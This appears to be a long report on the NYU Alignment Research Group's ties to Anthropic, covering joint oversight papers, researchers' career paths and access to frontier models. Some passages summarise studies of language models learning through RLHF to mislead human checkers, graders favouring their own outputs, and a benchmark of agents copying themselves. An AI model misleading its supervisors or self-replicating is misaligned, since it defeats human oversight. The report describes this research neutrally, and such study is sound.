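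- Funding: who paid. Acknowledgements usually list grants and free credits, but often leave out the working time that an employer contributes.

The tests often give different results, and a paper that fails the affiliation test can still be closely connected to both institutions.

### An Anthropic experiment on an NYU dataset

In November 2022, a few months into his leave, Bowman published a sandwiching experiment of the kind he had proposed for ARG. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable model just by talking to it. The paper lists Bowman only under Anthropic. The only other affiliations listed are Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and an independent researcher.

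One of the two tasks, QuALITY, came from NYU, although the university is not in the affiliation line. Bowman, He He and others built it there as a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants in the experiment had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. The other task, MMLU, consists largely of practice exam questions, many on specialised subjects such as law.

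Surge AI hired two groups of five people, one for each task. Participants answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. They could question the model however they liked and restart the conversation if they suspected a mistake. They also stated how confident they were in each answer.

The experiment was easier than full sandwiching because an existing answer key replaced the experts, participants couldn't retrain the model, and they saw the correct answer after every question. People supervising a model on an unsolved problem wouldn't get that feedback.

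| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75% | 77% |
| Four people's combined vote, without the model | 66% | 50% |
| Four people's combined vote, with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On both tasks, a person using the model beat the model's best result by about 10 percentage points. The average person using the model scored 28 points higher than unaided people on QuALITY and 18 points higher on MMLU. The largest gain over unaided people was 36 points, from a combined vote on QuALITY that gave more weight to confident answers.

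Even when the participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 88% of the time on QuALITY and 81% on MMLU. Bowman and colleagues did not think the method was good enough for high-stakes decisions. They presented it as a simple baseline and as evidence that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models.

### The two participants who were too good

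Each group had five members, but the results cover only four. Working without the model, one person in each group scored far higher than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Both also beat the model's best score, so Bowman and colleagues left them out. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought one was probably unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

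Two of the ten people Surge AI hired turned out not to need this model. Leaving them out fits the design, since sandwiching is about people who know less than the model and these two apparently didn't. But it means the experiment is evidence only that a model can help people who are worse at a task than it is, not that it can help everyone a company might hire to check a model's work.

Excluding the fifth person also probably makes the gain look larger. With that person included, the average unaided score would have been about 63% instead of 57% on MMLU, and about 57% instead of 49% on QuALITY. Someone who already scores 84% or 89% has little room to improve, so the average gain would probably have shrunk. The 10-point lead over the model is more reliable, because strong participants would probably have done well with help too. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge the selection effect and add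 that removing such people makes it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help.

This is also mainly an Anthropic paper by the other tests. Bowman led the project, wrote much of the text and did most of the experimental work. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Most of the roughly 50 authors are listed because they helped build unpublished models or infrastructure that the experiment needed. The acknowledgements list no outside funder.

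NYU contributed the dataset and is credited only indirectly, through a citation. A count of joint papers would not include this one, although ARG's founder was carrying out part of ARG's published agenda in it.

### A debate experiment at NYU

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used QuALITY to test debate. People argued over the right answer to a question about a story that the judge hadn't read. All seven authors listed NYU as an affiliation. David Rein also listed Cohere, another language model developer, and Bowman also listed Anthropic. The four contact addresses are all at NYU.

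In each debate, one debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Both had read the story. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified. After each round, the judge estimated how likely each answer was to be correct and decided whether to continue.

The researchers compared this with what they called consultancy, in which the judge talks to only one expert, who must defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback.

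To encourage judges to be honest about their uncertainty and not drag things out, the researchers scored them with a formula:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stopped immediately with a 50% guess would score −1. A judge who asked for two more rounds and ended 80% sure of the correct answer would score higher, at about −0.42. A leaderboard ranked judges by their average score, but their hourly pay did not depend on it.

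Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no detectable advantage. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful evidence and at arguing for wrong answers. The result with human experts is encouraging but not very secure. The researchers started the consultancies only in June 2023, four months after the first debates, and the mix of participants changed in between. When they adjusted for who was judging, the difference was only just significant (p = 0.0487).

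All 19 participants were NYU employees at the time: 12 undergraduates from its debate team, a master's student and six members of the research team. Those six knew the experiment's purpose, which is a weakness, though they could not have known which answer was correct when they judged.

According to the statement of contributions, people without an Anthropic affiliation did most of the practical work. Julian Michael led the development of the software, and Rein led the development of the AI debater. Every author except Bowman took part in the debating and judging. Bowman helped with experimental design, writing and overall direction, and is the only person credited with funding.

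That funding came from Open Philanthropy and from Eric and Wendy Schmidt, on the recommendation of the Schmidt Futures programme. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also supported the work. OpenAI gave free credits and access to a version of GPT-4 that could take in a whole story. Anthropic gave no money or models, according to the paper, so its visible contribution was smaller than that of OpenAI, its main competitor. This is an NYU paper that counts as joint only because Bowman listed both of his institutions.

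### GPQA

GPQA, released the same month, is a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard even for someone who can search the web. It has eight authors, with Rein listed first, according to *Samuel R. Bowman*, a publication list on the computer science bibliography dblp. Five of the eight also wrote the debate paper.

Questions like these are useful for scalable oversight. In the debate experiment, judges knew less than the debaters only because they hadn't read a story. Michael and colleagues saw this as a limitation and wanted future experiments to use hard questions from many fields, with known answers and plausible wrong ones. A hard chemistry question creates a more realistic gap, because someone without training in chemistry may be unable to check the answer even with plenty of time.

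GPQA's author list suggests an NYU project with one author from Anthropic, as in the debate paper, but this is an inference from the affiliations the same people listed on another paper. dblp does not record affiliations for each paper. It lists Bowman under NYU's linguistics department and does not mention Anthropic, so anyone who relied on it would also count his 2022 sandwiching experiment as NYU work. GPQA is therefore probably a joint paper, but the author list doesn't show who funded it or how they divided the work.

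### Three papers with no Anthropic model

Bowman (2023), who was both an NYU professor and an Anthropic researcher, was the sole author of *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. He listed both institutions on the April 2023 paper and gave his NYU email address. The paper surveys other people's published evidence and reports no new experiments. Bowman described its claims as fairly widely shared among the researchers developing these models, who mostly worked in private labs. He thought that scholars, advocates and lawmakers from outside that group should lead the decisions about what to do.

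Two months earlier, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had examined the more technical question of whether developers could get better behaviour from a model by building in people's preferences from the start. Developers usually train a model on a mass of internet text, including the offensive and false parts, and correct its behaviour afterwards.

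In the most successful method, an automatic classifier scored each sentence of the training text, for example for offensiveness, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learned from the bad sentences, but it also learned which marker went with them. When the researchers later prompted it with the "good" marker, its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the usual way. It did about as well as the ordinary model on standard language tasks.

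The paper's affiliation line lists Sussex, NYU, Northeastern, the nonprofit FAR AI and Anthropic. Bowman and Ethan Perez both listed NYU and Anthropic. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), includes the paper and says that Perez had the initial idea and Korbak turned it into an experiment. Bowman was one of four people who gave feedback.

The idea came from Perez, who listed affiliations with Anthropic, NYU and FAR AI. The thesis does not connect the idea to any one of the three, so his Anthropic affiliation doesn't show that the company set the question.

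The researchers trained the models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They also compared the results with GPT-3, which is about 1,400 times larger, through OpenAI's public API. The acknowledgements list support from the Schmidts, Open Philanthropy, Apple, the NSF and NYU's computing centre, and credits from OpenAI. Anthropic again contributed close to nothing to the models or the funding.

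*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, April 2024) studied what happens when developers use a language model to grade its own text. Arjun Panickssery listed the mentoring programme MATS as his affiliation, Shi Feng listed NYU, and Bowman listed both NYU and Anthropic.

The three researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which of the two it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

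A grader that recognises its own writing may be too generous to it, which could be a problem for anyone who uses models to supervise other models. Panickssery and colleagues trained models on unrelated tasks, such as judging the length of a summary, to rule out some other explanations for the correlation between recognition and preference. They did not think the correlation proved that recognition leads to preference.

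The question matters to Anthropic because it uses models to help train other models, but the experiments did not include a Claude model. This could be because the experiment required training the models, and researchers can train Llama 2 on their own machines and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. It is impossible to tell from the paper whether Bowman's position was also a factor.

### A joint paper built on Claude

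*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper that came out in June, depended heavily on Anthropic's own models. Bowman was not an author. Ten of the 15 authors listed Anthropic, and only He He listed NYU. Feng was also an author, but by then listed George Washington University.

The paper belongs to the same line of research as sandwiching and debate, which try to improve people's judgement of a model's answers. Wen and colleagues tried to do without human judgement by training a model on labels it had produced itself.

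Suppose the task is to mark a list of mathematical claims true or false. The method, called Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels with the highest value of

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both marked true. The number α sets how much predictability matters relative to consistency. Without the penalty for contradictions, the model could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

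Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method works step by step:

1. It starts with a small number of examples, such as eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, and fixes any contradictions this creates.
3. If the total score has gone up, it keeps the change. If the score has gone down, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The occasional step backwards helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

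On tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct answers. Wen and colleagues also tried their method on guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task on which models are much better than people. It reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people.

The method can only bring out concepts that a model already has. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance. This is a serious limitation if developers want a model to follow preferences it couldn't predict.

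These tests mostly used Llama 3, which anyone can download. For the final experiment, the researchers took the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, from before Anthropic turned it into an assistant, and used the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers. They trained a grader on those labels and an assistant on the grader's scores. For comparison, they trained another assistant with human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses for its products. On average, the two assistants got similar scores from another Anthropic system, the grader for Claude 4 Opus. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

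Few people outside Anthropic could have run that experiment. But the affiliation line doesn't show whether He worked with Claude directly or contributed in some other way, such as advising on the method. The paper shows that an NYU professor took part in a project that used company models, but not that NYU had access to them.

### The joint papers by date

The table lists papers whose affiliation lines name both institutions. The search began with dblp's list of Bowman's publications as of October 2024 and added the 2025 paper with He. "Unconfirmed" means the paper may have had funding, but the source is not established.

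| Date | Paper | Authors listing Anthropic | Models | Acknowledged support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Korbak and colleagues, on pretraining | Bowman and Perez | Small models trained from scratch; GPT-3 | The Schmidts, Open Philanthropy, Apple, NSF; NYU computing; OpenAI credits |
| April 2023 | Bowman, survey of language models | Bowman | None (no experiments) | Unconfirmed |
| November 2023 | Michael and colleagues, on debate | Bowman | GPT-4 | The Schmidts, Open Philanthropy, NSF; OpenAI credits |
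| April 2024 | Panickssery and colleagues, on self-preference | Bowman | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 | Unconfirmed |
| June 2025 | Wen and colleagues, on training without human labels | Ten of 15 authors | Llama 3 and several Claude models | Unconfirmed |

There are almost certainly more than five joint papers. dblp lists another eight preprints from 2023 and 2024, including GPQA, that Bowman wrote with at least one person whose only affiliation on a paper in the table was NYU. Their subjects include whether models' stated reasoning is faithful and whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. Any of the eight would count as joint if Bowman listed both institutions on it, as he did on four of the papers in the table, but he didn't list both on the sandwiching experiment.

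The search is also likely to miss papers that other people at NYU wrote with Anthropic. The NYU Alignment Research Group has no publication list. He He, Mengye Ren and their students may have written joint papers without Bowman. Pavel Izmailov may have too, and listing both of his jobs on a paper would be enough to make it joint.

This makes it hard to say whether output fell after 2024. The table has four papers from the 15 months to April 2024 and only one since, but some drop would appear even if nothing had changed, because the search covered Bowman's work far more thoroughly up to October 2024 than afterwards. If all eight likely papers were joint, there would be seven for 2023 and five for the first nine months of 2024, about the same rate.

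Bowman had stopped taking new students, so a fall in the number of papers he wrote with NYU students would not be surprising. The June 2025 paper shows that joint work continued in some form after 2024. It differs from the earlier papers in the table because its NYU author was a professor who had stayed at the university, most of its other authors were at Anthropic, and its main experiment ran on Claude.

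## Where students and postdocs went

Bowman's co-authors at NYU were mostly students, postdocs and research staff on temporary contracts, so most of them were always going to leave. Five people who worked with him there after 2022 have a next job on public record, and none of those jobs was at Anthropic. So far, this suggests that ARG was not mainly a way for Anthropic to find researchers, but the later careers of at least three others are unknown, which is a lot for a group this small.

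### What counts as a placement

Placements at Anthropic (first jobs after leaving ARG) are easy to overcount, because a person can have links to both NYU and Anthropic without having moved from ARG to the company.

Internships and contract work don't count as departures, because the student is still at the university. Angelica Chen, whom Bowman co-advised, worked at Google twice as a student researcher during her doctorate, for seven months in 2021 and about ten months in 2022 and 2023, according to her personal page.

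Jacob Pfau, who joined ARG as a doctoral student in autumn 2022, had a closer tie to Anthropic. According to his résumé, he began working for the company as a contractor in December 2023, helping to write a report on AI moral patienthood, the question of whether AI systems' own interests could matter morally. He had a master's degree in philosophy, so the work suited him, and Bowman's research at Anthropic later included the welfare of AI systems. The résumé does not mention who arranged the contract. However, Pfau was still an NYU student at the time, and his next job was elsewhere.

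Yanda Chen finished a doctorate in 2024 and now works at Anthropic. He He, one of ARG's leaders, advised Chen with Kathleen McKeown and Zhou Yu. McKeown and Yu are professors at Columbia, so the degree was probably from there, not NYU.

Some people who joined Anthropic have NYU degrees but no connection with ARG. Amanda Askell wrote an NYU philosophy thesis on infinite ethics and worked on OpenAI's policy team before joining Anthropic. Deep Ganguli earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience at NYU and was research director of a Stanford AI institute before he started Anthropic's societal impacts team.

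### Eleven people with links to the group

The NYU Alignment Research Group does not list its members on its home page, so the table covers eleven people with some link to the group's professors or its papers. "First known job" means the earliest job on record after each person's time at NYU or, for Pfau, during it.

| Name | Role at NYU | Advisers or lab | Left NYU | First known job | Latest known job |
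|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | Doctoral student, then part-time collaborator | Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela | Date unknown | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Yanda Chen | Probably a Columbia student with an NYU co-adviser | He He, Kathleen McKeown and Zhou Yu | Finished doctorate in 2024 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Shi Feng | Postdoc | Bowman and He He | 2024 | George Washington University | George Washington University |
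| Julian Michael | Research scientist | Worked with Bowman | Date unknown | Scale AI | Meta |
| David Rein | Researcher | Worked with Bowman | Probably 2024 or 2025 | METR | METR |
| Asa Cooper Stickland | Postdoc | Bowman | Date unknown | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
| Jacob Pfau | Doctoral student | Bowman and He He | May still be enrolled | UK AI Security Institute | Resolution |
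| Salsabila Mahdi | Researcher on the debate paper | Worked with Bowman | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jackson Petty | Doctoral student | Tal Linzen's lab | Still a student when last listed | None yet | None yet |
| Angelica Chen | Doctoral student | Cho and Bowman | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jason Phang | Doctoral student | Bowman, Cho and Krzysztof Geras | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

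Perez has the strongest connection to both institutions, but he doesn't clearly count as someone who left ARG for Anthropic. In his biography on a conference website, Underline's *Ethan Perez*, he described himself as an Anthropic research scientist who also spent some time at NYU working with Bowman's group on AI safety. His doctorate was from NYU, under Cho and Kiela. He doesn't say when he joined Anthropic, but he listed it as his affiliation on a paper in February 2023, when ARG was less than a year old. He may have joined the company before the group existed, and if he joined afterwards, he can't have trained in the group for long. His case is closer to that of a company researcher returning to help a university group.

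Of the five people whose path after ARG is clear, three went to organizations outside the AI companies that study or test AI systems. Cooper Stickland is a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, according to his personal site, *Asa Cooper Stickland*. His work there includes RepliBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can copy themselves without human help.

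Pfau joined the same institute before finishing his doctorate. MATS's *Jacob Pfau* describes him as a research scientist at the institute and a doctoral student at NYU, working on scalable oversight. By June 2026 he had moved to Resolution, a nonprofit he founded with six others that seeks stronger reasons for confidence in alignment than experiments alone can give. Its research agenda includes debate, one of the methods ARG set out to test in 2022.

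Rein, one of Bowman's former researchers at NYU, now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems, including Anthropic's, can do. In January 2026 Rein explained METR's "time horizon" on episode *47* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. The example in the episode's introduction is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

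According to dblp, Rein published a paper with Michael in September 2024 on training models to win debates. By July 2025, Rein was publishing with METR researchers on whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. Rein probably moved between those dates, though this is inferred only from publications.

Feng is the only one of the five who took a university post. He was previously a postdoc in ARG under Bowman, according to MATS's *Shi Feng*. He now runs a lab at George Washington University that studies how models learn to mislead the people supervising them. The university reported in *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) that the lab received $820,000 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A collaborator at Harvard received another $680,000. The same funder helped to start ARG and is now paying for similar research in Feng's lab.

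The NYU Center for Data Science lists Julian Michael as a research scientist working on scalable oversight, with a special interest in debate. Michael later headed a safety and evaluation lab at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and then moved to Meta, an Anthropic competitor, to work on safety, evaluation and alignment.

### Counting the destinations

Of the eleven people in the table, two went to Anthropic, one to another company, three to government or nonprofit bodies and one to a university. One was still a student when last listed, and three have no later job on record.

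Perez and Yanda Chen are the only two people known to have gone to Anthropic. Of the other nine, five have a known next job, none of them at Anthropic. If the three whose next jobs are unknown all went there, Anthropic would have taken three of the eight in this group who have left or taken a job, so the count can't rule out that it was ARG's most common destination.

The people whose later jobs are unknown include Angelica Chen and Phang, who were Bowman's doctoral students. We would learn most about his influence from the careers of people who worked with him for years. Company jobs could also be more common among the unknown cases than among the known ones, because a new professor nearly always has a university web page, while someone who joins a company may stop updating a student site.

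Another way to count is to follow a list of people chosen without regard to where they ended up. Bowman had nine co-authors on the debate paper and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that came out the same month. Four have a later job on record: Michael, Rein, Cooper Stickland and Richard Yuanzhe Pang, who finished a doctorate in 2024 and went to Meta. Petty was still at NYU when last listed. No later job is on record for the other four (Mahdi, Julien Dirani, Vishakh Padmakumar and Betty Li Hou). Again, nobody is known to have gone to Anthropic, but the destinations of half of those who left are unknown.

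The record is more complete for He He, one of ARG's leaders. He He advised or co-advised six doctoral students and postdocs who finished in 2023 or 2024. Three are now assistant professors, and the others are at Anthropic (Yanda Chen), Meta and Google DeepMind. Not all six worked in ARG.

### Other groups

Even a clear flow of people from ARG to Anthropic would mean little if every strong machine learning group sent people there, so two other NYU groups are useful comparisons. Julia Kempe's group is the closer match in one respect, because she too has held senior jobs at AI companies. Andrew Gordon Wilson runs a larger group that works on the foundations of machine learning, where Pavel Izmailov did his doctorate.

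NYU's list of past members of Kempe's group includes several doctoral students from EPFL, MIT and Amsterdam whom Meta hosted. This section omits them for the same reason that Yanda Chen is a doubtful case, which leaves six NYU doctoral students and faculty fellows (a type of postdoc) who finished between 2024 and 2026. NYU's page for Wilson's group lists eleven alumni and their current jobs, which may not be their first after leaving the group.

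| Group | Anthropic | Other companies | Government and nonprofits | Universities | Unknown or still a student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven people linked to ARG | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The same without Perez and Yanda Chen | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| He He's doctoral students and postdocs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Kempe's doctoral students and fellows | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wilson's alumni | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

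The only Anthropic job in Wilson's row is Izmailov's, which he held alongside his NYU professorship. Anthropic also bought Coefficient Bio, which another of Wilson's alumni, Samuel Stanton, had founded. If you count Stanton, Wilson's group, which Bowman didn't run, has as many links to Anthropic as the eleven people around ARG do.

Three of the five ARG researchers with a clear path went to government or nonprofit bodies, compared with none of the 17 people from Kempe's and Wilson's groups, most of whom went to companies, including a bank and a trading firm. The difference is probably due to ARG's subject. Bowman recruited people who were already worried about the risks of advanced AI, and organisations such as METR and the UK institute want such researchers. The numbers are too small to support a much stronger conclusion.

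Students elsewhere may still follow a professor to a company. Danqi Chen, a Princeton computer scientist, spent the 2025–26 academic year at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, while remaining a professor. One of her postdocs, Yong Lin, left Princeton in 2025, and Chen lists his first job as Thinking Machines Lab too. It isn't clear which of them went first, or whether either influenced the other.

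Lin has since moved to Meta. So has Zexuan Zhong, who finished a doctorate with Chen in 2024 and went first to xAI. Because people in this field can change employers within a year or two, a list of current jobs (like Wilson's) is weaker evidence of a group's influence than a list of first jobs.

### How people found their next jobs

Nobody has published how these particular researchers got their jobs, but the channels open to them are fairly well documented.

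In his launch essay for ARG, its founder, Bowman, especially recommended that readers looking for work consider five places doing experiments on language: Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research (a nonprofit) and Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley. He disclosed that he had been spending time at Anthropic. He warned that some of these places were plausibly doing some of the most dangerous work in AI, but thought that if they were hiring safety researchers, it was worth helping those researchers succeed.

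For people who wanted to join Anthropic, working with Bowman on a project probably mattered more than general advice. According to the FAQ on his NYU pages, he could refer people to the company only after working directly with them for several months. A referral can help an application stand out, but it doesn't guarantee an offer.

Under the rule, an NYU student who spent a year running debate experiments with Bowman can get a referral to Anthropic, but a student with equally good grades who took a machine learning course and emailed him for advice about a job there can't. This is reasonable from Bowman's side, since he can't honestly vouch for someone whose work he hasn't seen. But it means that working on one of his projects gave students a possible advantage in Anthropic's hiring that working with most other NYU professors did not.

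Feng, Cooper Stickland, Pfau, Rein and Michael almost certainly met the condition. None of them went to Anthropic afterwards, though Pfau had an earlier contract there. They may not have applied, may have been rejected, or may have turned the company down. The rule shows that a route to Anthropic existed, but not how many people used it.

Researchers also moved through fellowships, including into ARG. Cooper Stickland was in the winter 2022 cohort of MATS, the mentoring programme, while finishing a doctorate at Edinburgh. According to MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*, his mentor was Owain Evans, and the work led to papers on whether language models can become aware of their own situation. He then became a postdoc at ARG and later went to the UK institute.

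MATS now does some of what ARG used to do. Bowman was a mentor there in 2026, when he was not taking students at NYU, and Feng mentors there too. A fellow who works with Bowman for long enough could qualify for a referral without ever having been at NYU, so people who want to work with him have less reason to go through the university than they did in 2022.

Pay may also draw people away from universities. The NYU Alignment Research Group offered at least $90,000 a year for its 2023 postdoc or research scientist post, a one-year appointment that was renewable if the work went well. Companies generally pay researchers more, though the salaries of the people in the table aren't public. Resolution, the nonprofit that Pfau helped to found, told applicants in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it paid well above the norm for universities and nonprofits but could not match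 the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

This is a good reason to expect university groups to lose people to companies, but it explains less about ARG, where only one of the five took a company job first. The short contracts may have mattered more. A postdoc on a one-year term has to keep looking for a more permanent job, whether or not companies pay more, and Bowman had stopped hiring for the next two academic years.

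### What was left at NYU

Most of Bowman's doctoral students already had another adviser who could supervise them when he went on leave. The NYU Center for Data Science's *People*, a directory from 2024, lists at least four doctoral students with Bowman as an adviser. Cho also advised Angelica Chen, Cho and Geras also advised Phang, and He He also advised Pfau. Only Nikita Nangia had no other adviser.

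The other advisers seem to have taken over. Jacob Pfau's page at the NYU Center for Data Science still describes him as working under Bowman and He, but lists only He as his faculty adviser. Angelica Chen's own page names only Cho. Neither page explains why Bowman isn't listed as an adviser, and students often describe their supervision loosely, but both pages are consistent with his gradual withdrawal from supervision at NYU.

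The loss of postdocs and research scientists was probably harder to make up. They do much of the daily supervision in most university labs, and ARG depended on them more than most because its founder was at Anthropic. Feng left in 2024, and Michael, Rein and Cooper Stickland have also left. Michael and Rein had led much of the practical work on the debate experiment. Bowman had stopped hiring, so he wasn't replacing them.

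He He also lost several experienced people at about the same time, when three doctoral students and two postdocs finished in 2024. Bowman had also advised one of them, Feng. Successful labs normally have years like that, but this one came as Bowman, by his own account, was giving up the leadership of ARG. The group therefore probably had noticeably fewer senior researchers at the end of 2024 than a year earlier, though outsiders can't count the difference without membership lists for both dates.

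He He and Mengye Ren, the two leaders present at NYU, are assistant professors, usually the rank before tenure. The third leader, who was on leave, was the only one known to have tenure. That is a weak position for a research group, because assistant professors must build their own record before the university decides whether to keep them, and time spent holding together a group that someone else founded may not help them much.

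In July 2026, NYU announced that Microsoft had chosen ARG for its new External Red Team Alliance, a network of universities on six continents that study the safety and security of AI systems. Membership came with a $25,000 gift that the group could spend on any of its research, enough to pay a postdoc for a little over three months at the minimum salary in the 2023 advertisement. The gift suggests that ARG was still active and that Microsoft thought its work worth supporting, but it is weaker evidence that the group had the money to grow.

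It is unclear whether ARG still recruits as a group. In his launch essay, Bowman expected to take on a couple more doctoral students and put out another open call for staff. The 2023 postdoc advertisement followed, but the group's home page now lists no vacancies. Students may still be able to come to NYU to work on alignment, because doctoral students apply to a department or to the Center for Data Science and then work with a professor there. But several of the senior ARG researchers they could once have approached have left.

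NYU's wider group of language researchers has not shrunk. The 2023 advertisement described the Machine Learning for Language group, which overlaps with ARG, as having five lead professors when Bowman was already on leave. The group now lists six, including Bowman, so students have five others to work with on language models. Whether those professors will supervise work on the longer-term risks that ARG was set up to study depends on their interests.

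The shortage of places for beginners extends beyond NYU. When Resolution announced itself, it planned to grow to between 40 and 80 full-time staff within two years, but not to hire people so early in their careers that they need a lot of mentoring. It admitted that it might make things worse for them by hiring experienced researchers who could have been their mentors. As one remedy, it suggested that the field create more postdoc-like posts for younger researchers with their own ideas. ARG was offering such a post in 2023.

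## Access: what the ties made possible

Few of ARG's researchers seem to have moved to Anthropic, but while they were at NYU they could still have benefited from the company's models, its computers or its employees' advice.

Access here means being able to use what outsiders can't. There are several kinds, and people can have one without the others. Anyone with a credit card can ask Claude questions, but normally only Anthropic's staff can work with its weights, the parameters it learned in training.

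| Kind of access | What a researcher can do with it | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Send questions to a released model, for a fee or with free credits | Anyone. ARG's papers mostly used OpenAI's models |
| Early or unreleased models | Test a model before its release, or one that never comes out | Bowman, in his 2022 sandwiching experiment. Other NYU researchers got results from such models at least once |
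| Weights and training runs | Look inside a model, retrain it, or compare versions from different stages of training | Anthropic's staff for Claude. Anyone for open-weight models, whose weights are free to download |
| Computing | Train and run large models | Anthropic's staff. ARG had NYU's machines and some cloud computing |
| Internal records of deployed systems | Study how people use a product, what goes wrong, and the data behind it | Anthropic's staff |
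| Knowledge of which problems matter | Choose questions that fit the systems companies are about to build | Bowman, and probably the people he advised |

The argument that the ties were worth having needs three premises:

1. Researchers need frontier models to answer some important safety questions.
2. To get access to those models, they have to work for a frontier company or collaborate closely with one.
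3. What they learn comes back to the university or the public.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

In its 2023 postdoc advertisement, the NYU Alignment Research Group promised "30+ high-end GPUs on a good day", plus some cloud computing. GPUs are the chips used to train and run language models. The new researcher would share the GPUs with other NYU units, including a machine learning lab with 18 lead professors.

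If each of NYU's 30 GPUs sustained 100 trillion calculations a second, a realistic rate for the best chips of the time, together they would perform roughly 10²³ calculations in a year of running day and night. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) puts the training of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations. At that rate, NYU's GPUs would have needed about 27 years to train it.

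ARG therefore could not have trained a frontier model, but most of its research didn't require that. It could train small models, adapt medium-sized ones and pay to query large ones. The harder problem was that methods such as debate need capable models. Michael and colleagues worried that a highly skilled dishonest debater might find strategies their human debaters had missed. They thought looking for those strategies might become practical only once AI systems could debate well.

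That is a reason to want more capable models, but researchers can often pay for access to those. Working inside a company matters more for questions that text from a finished model can't answer. For example, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, examines whether language models have any awareness of their own internal states. Its main experiments relied on the company's infrastructure for collecting activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, which aren't shown to customers who query Claude.

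Testing a model's alignment before release depends even more clearly on access. Outsiders can check whether an unreleased model would deceive its users only if Anthropic gives them access to it. Such tests are a form of evaluation, the focus of Bowman's group at Anthropic. He could hardly have done this work on Claude from NYU without an agreement with the company.

Researchers have also made important findings with models that almost any university can run. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training from human feedback makes a model better at being right or only at seeming right. Three of the nine authors listed Anthropic as an affiliation and three listed NYU, with Bowman listing both. The team still used two open-weight models with only 7 billion parameters each.

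In the main task, people had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long story. One of the two training methods raised the share of the model's wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65%, but barely improved its accuracy. This is close to the problem of the shop owner who can't check a translation, and the researchers demonstrated it without any private model.

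But a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. McKenzie and colleagues collected 11 tasks on which larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. When researchers at Google tried the tasks on PaLM, performance on seven of them started to improve again at the largest sizes. On another task, models first improved with size and then got worse. In both cases, someone who tested only small models would have predicted the wrong direction. This is probably the best general reason for safety researchers to want the largest models available.

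### Open-weight models in late 2026

Researchers need private access less than they did when ARG started, because open-weight models have come close to the best commercial ones. At its launch in October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on an index that combines many tests, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time that an open-weight model, or one about to become open, had scored so highly against the leading models.

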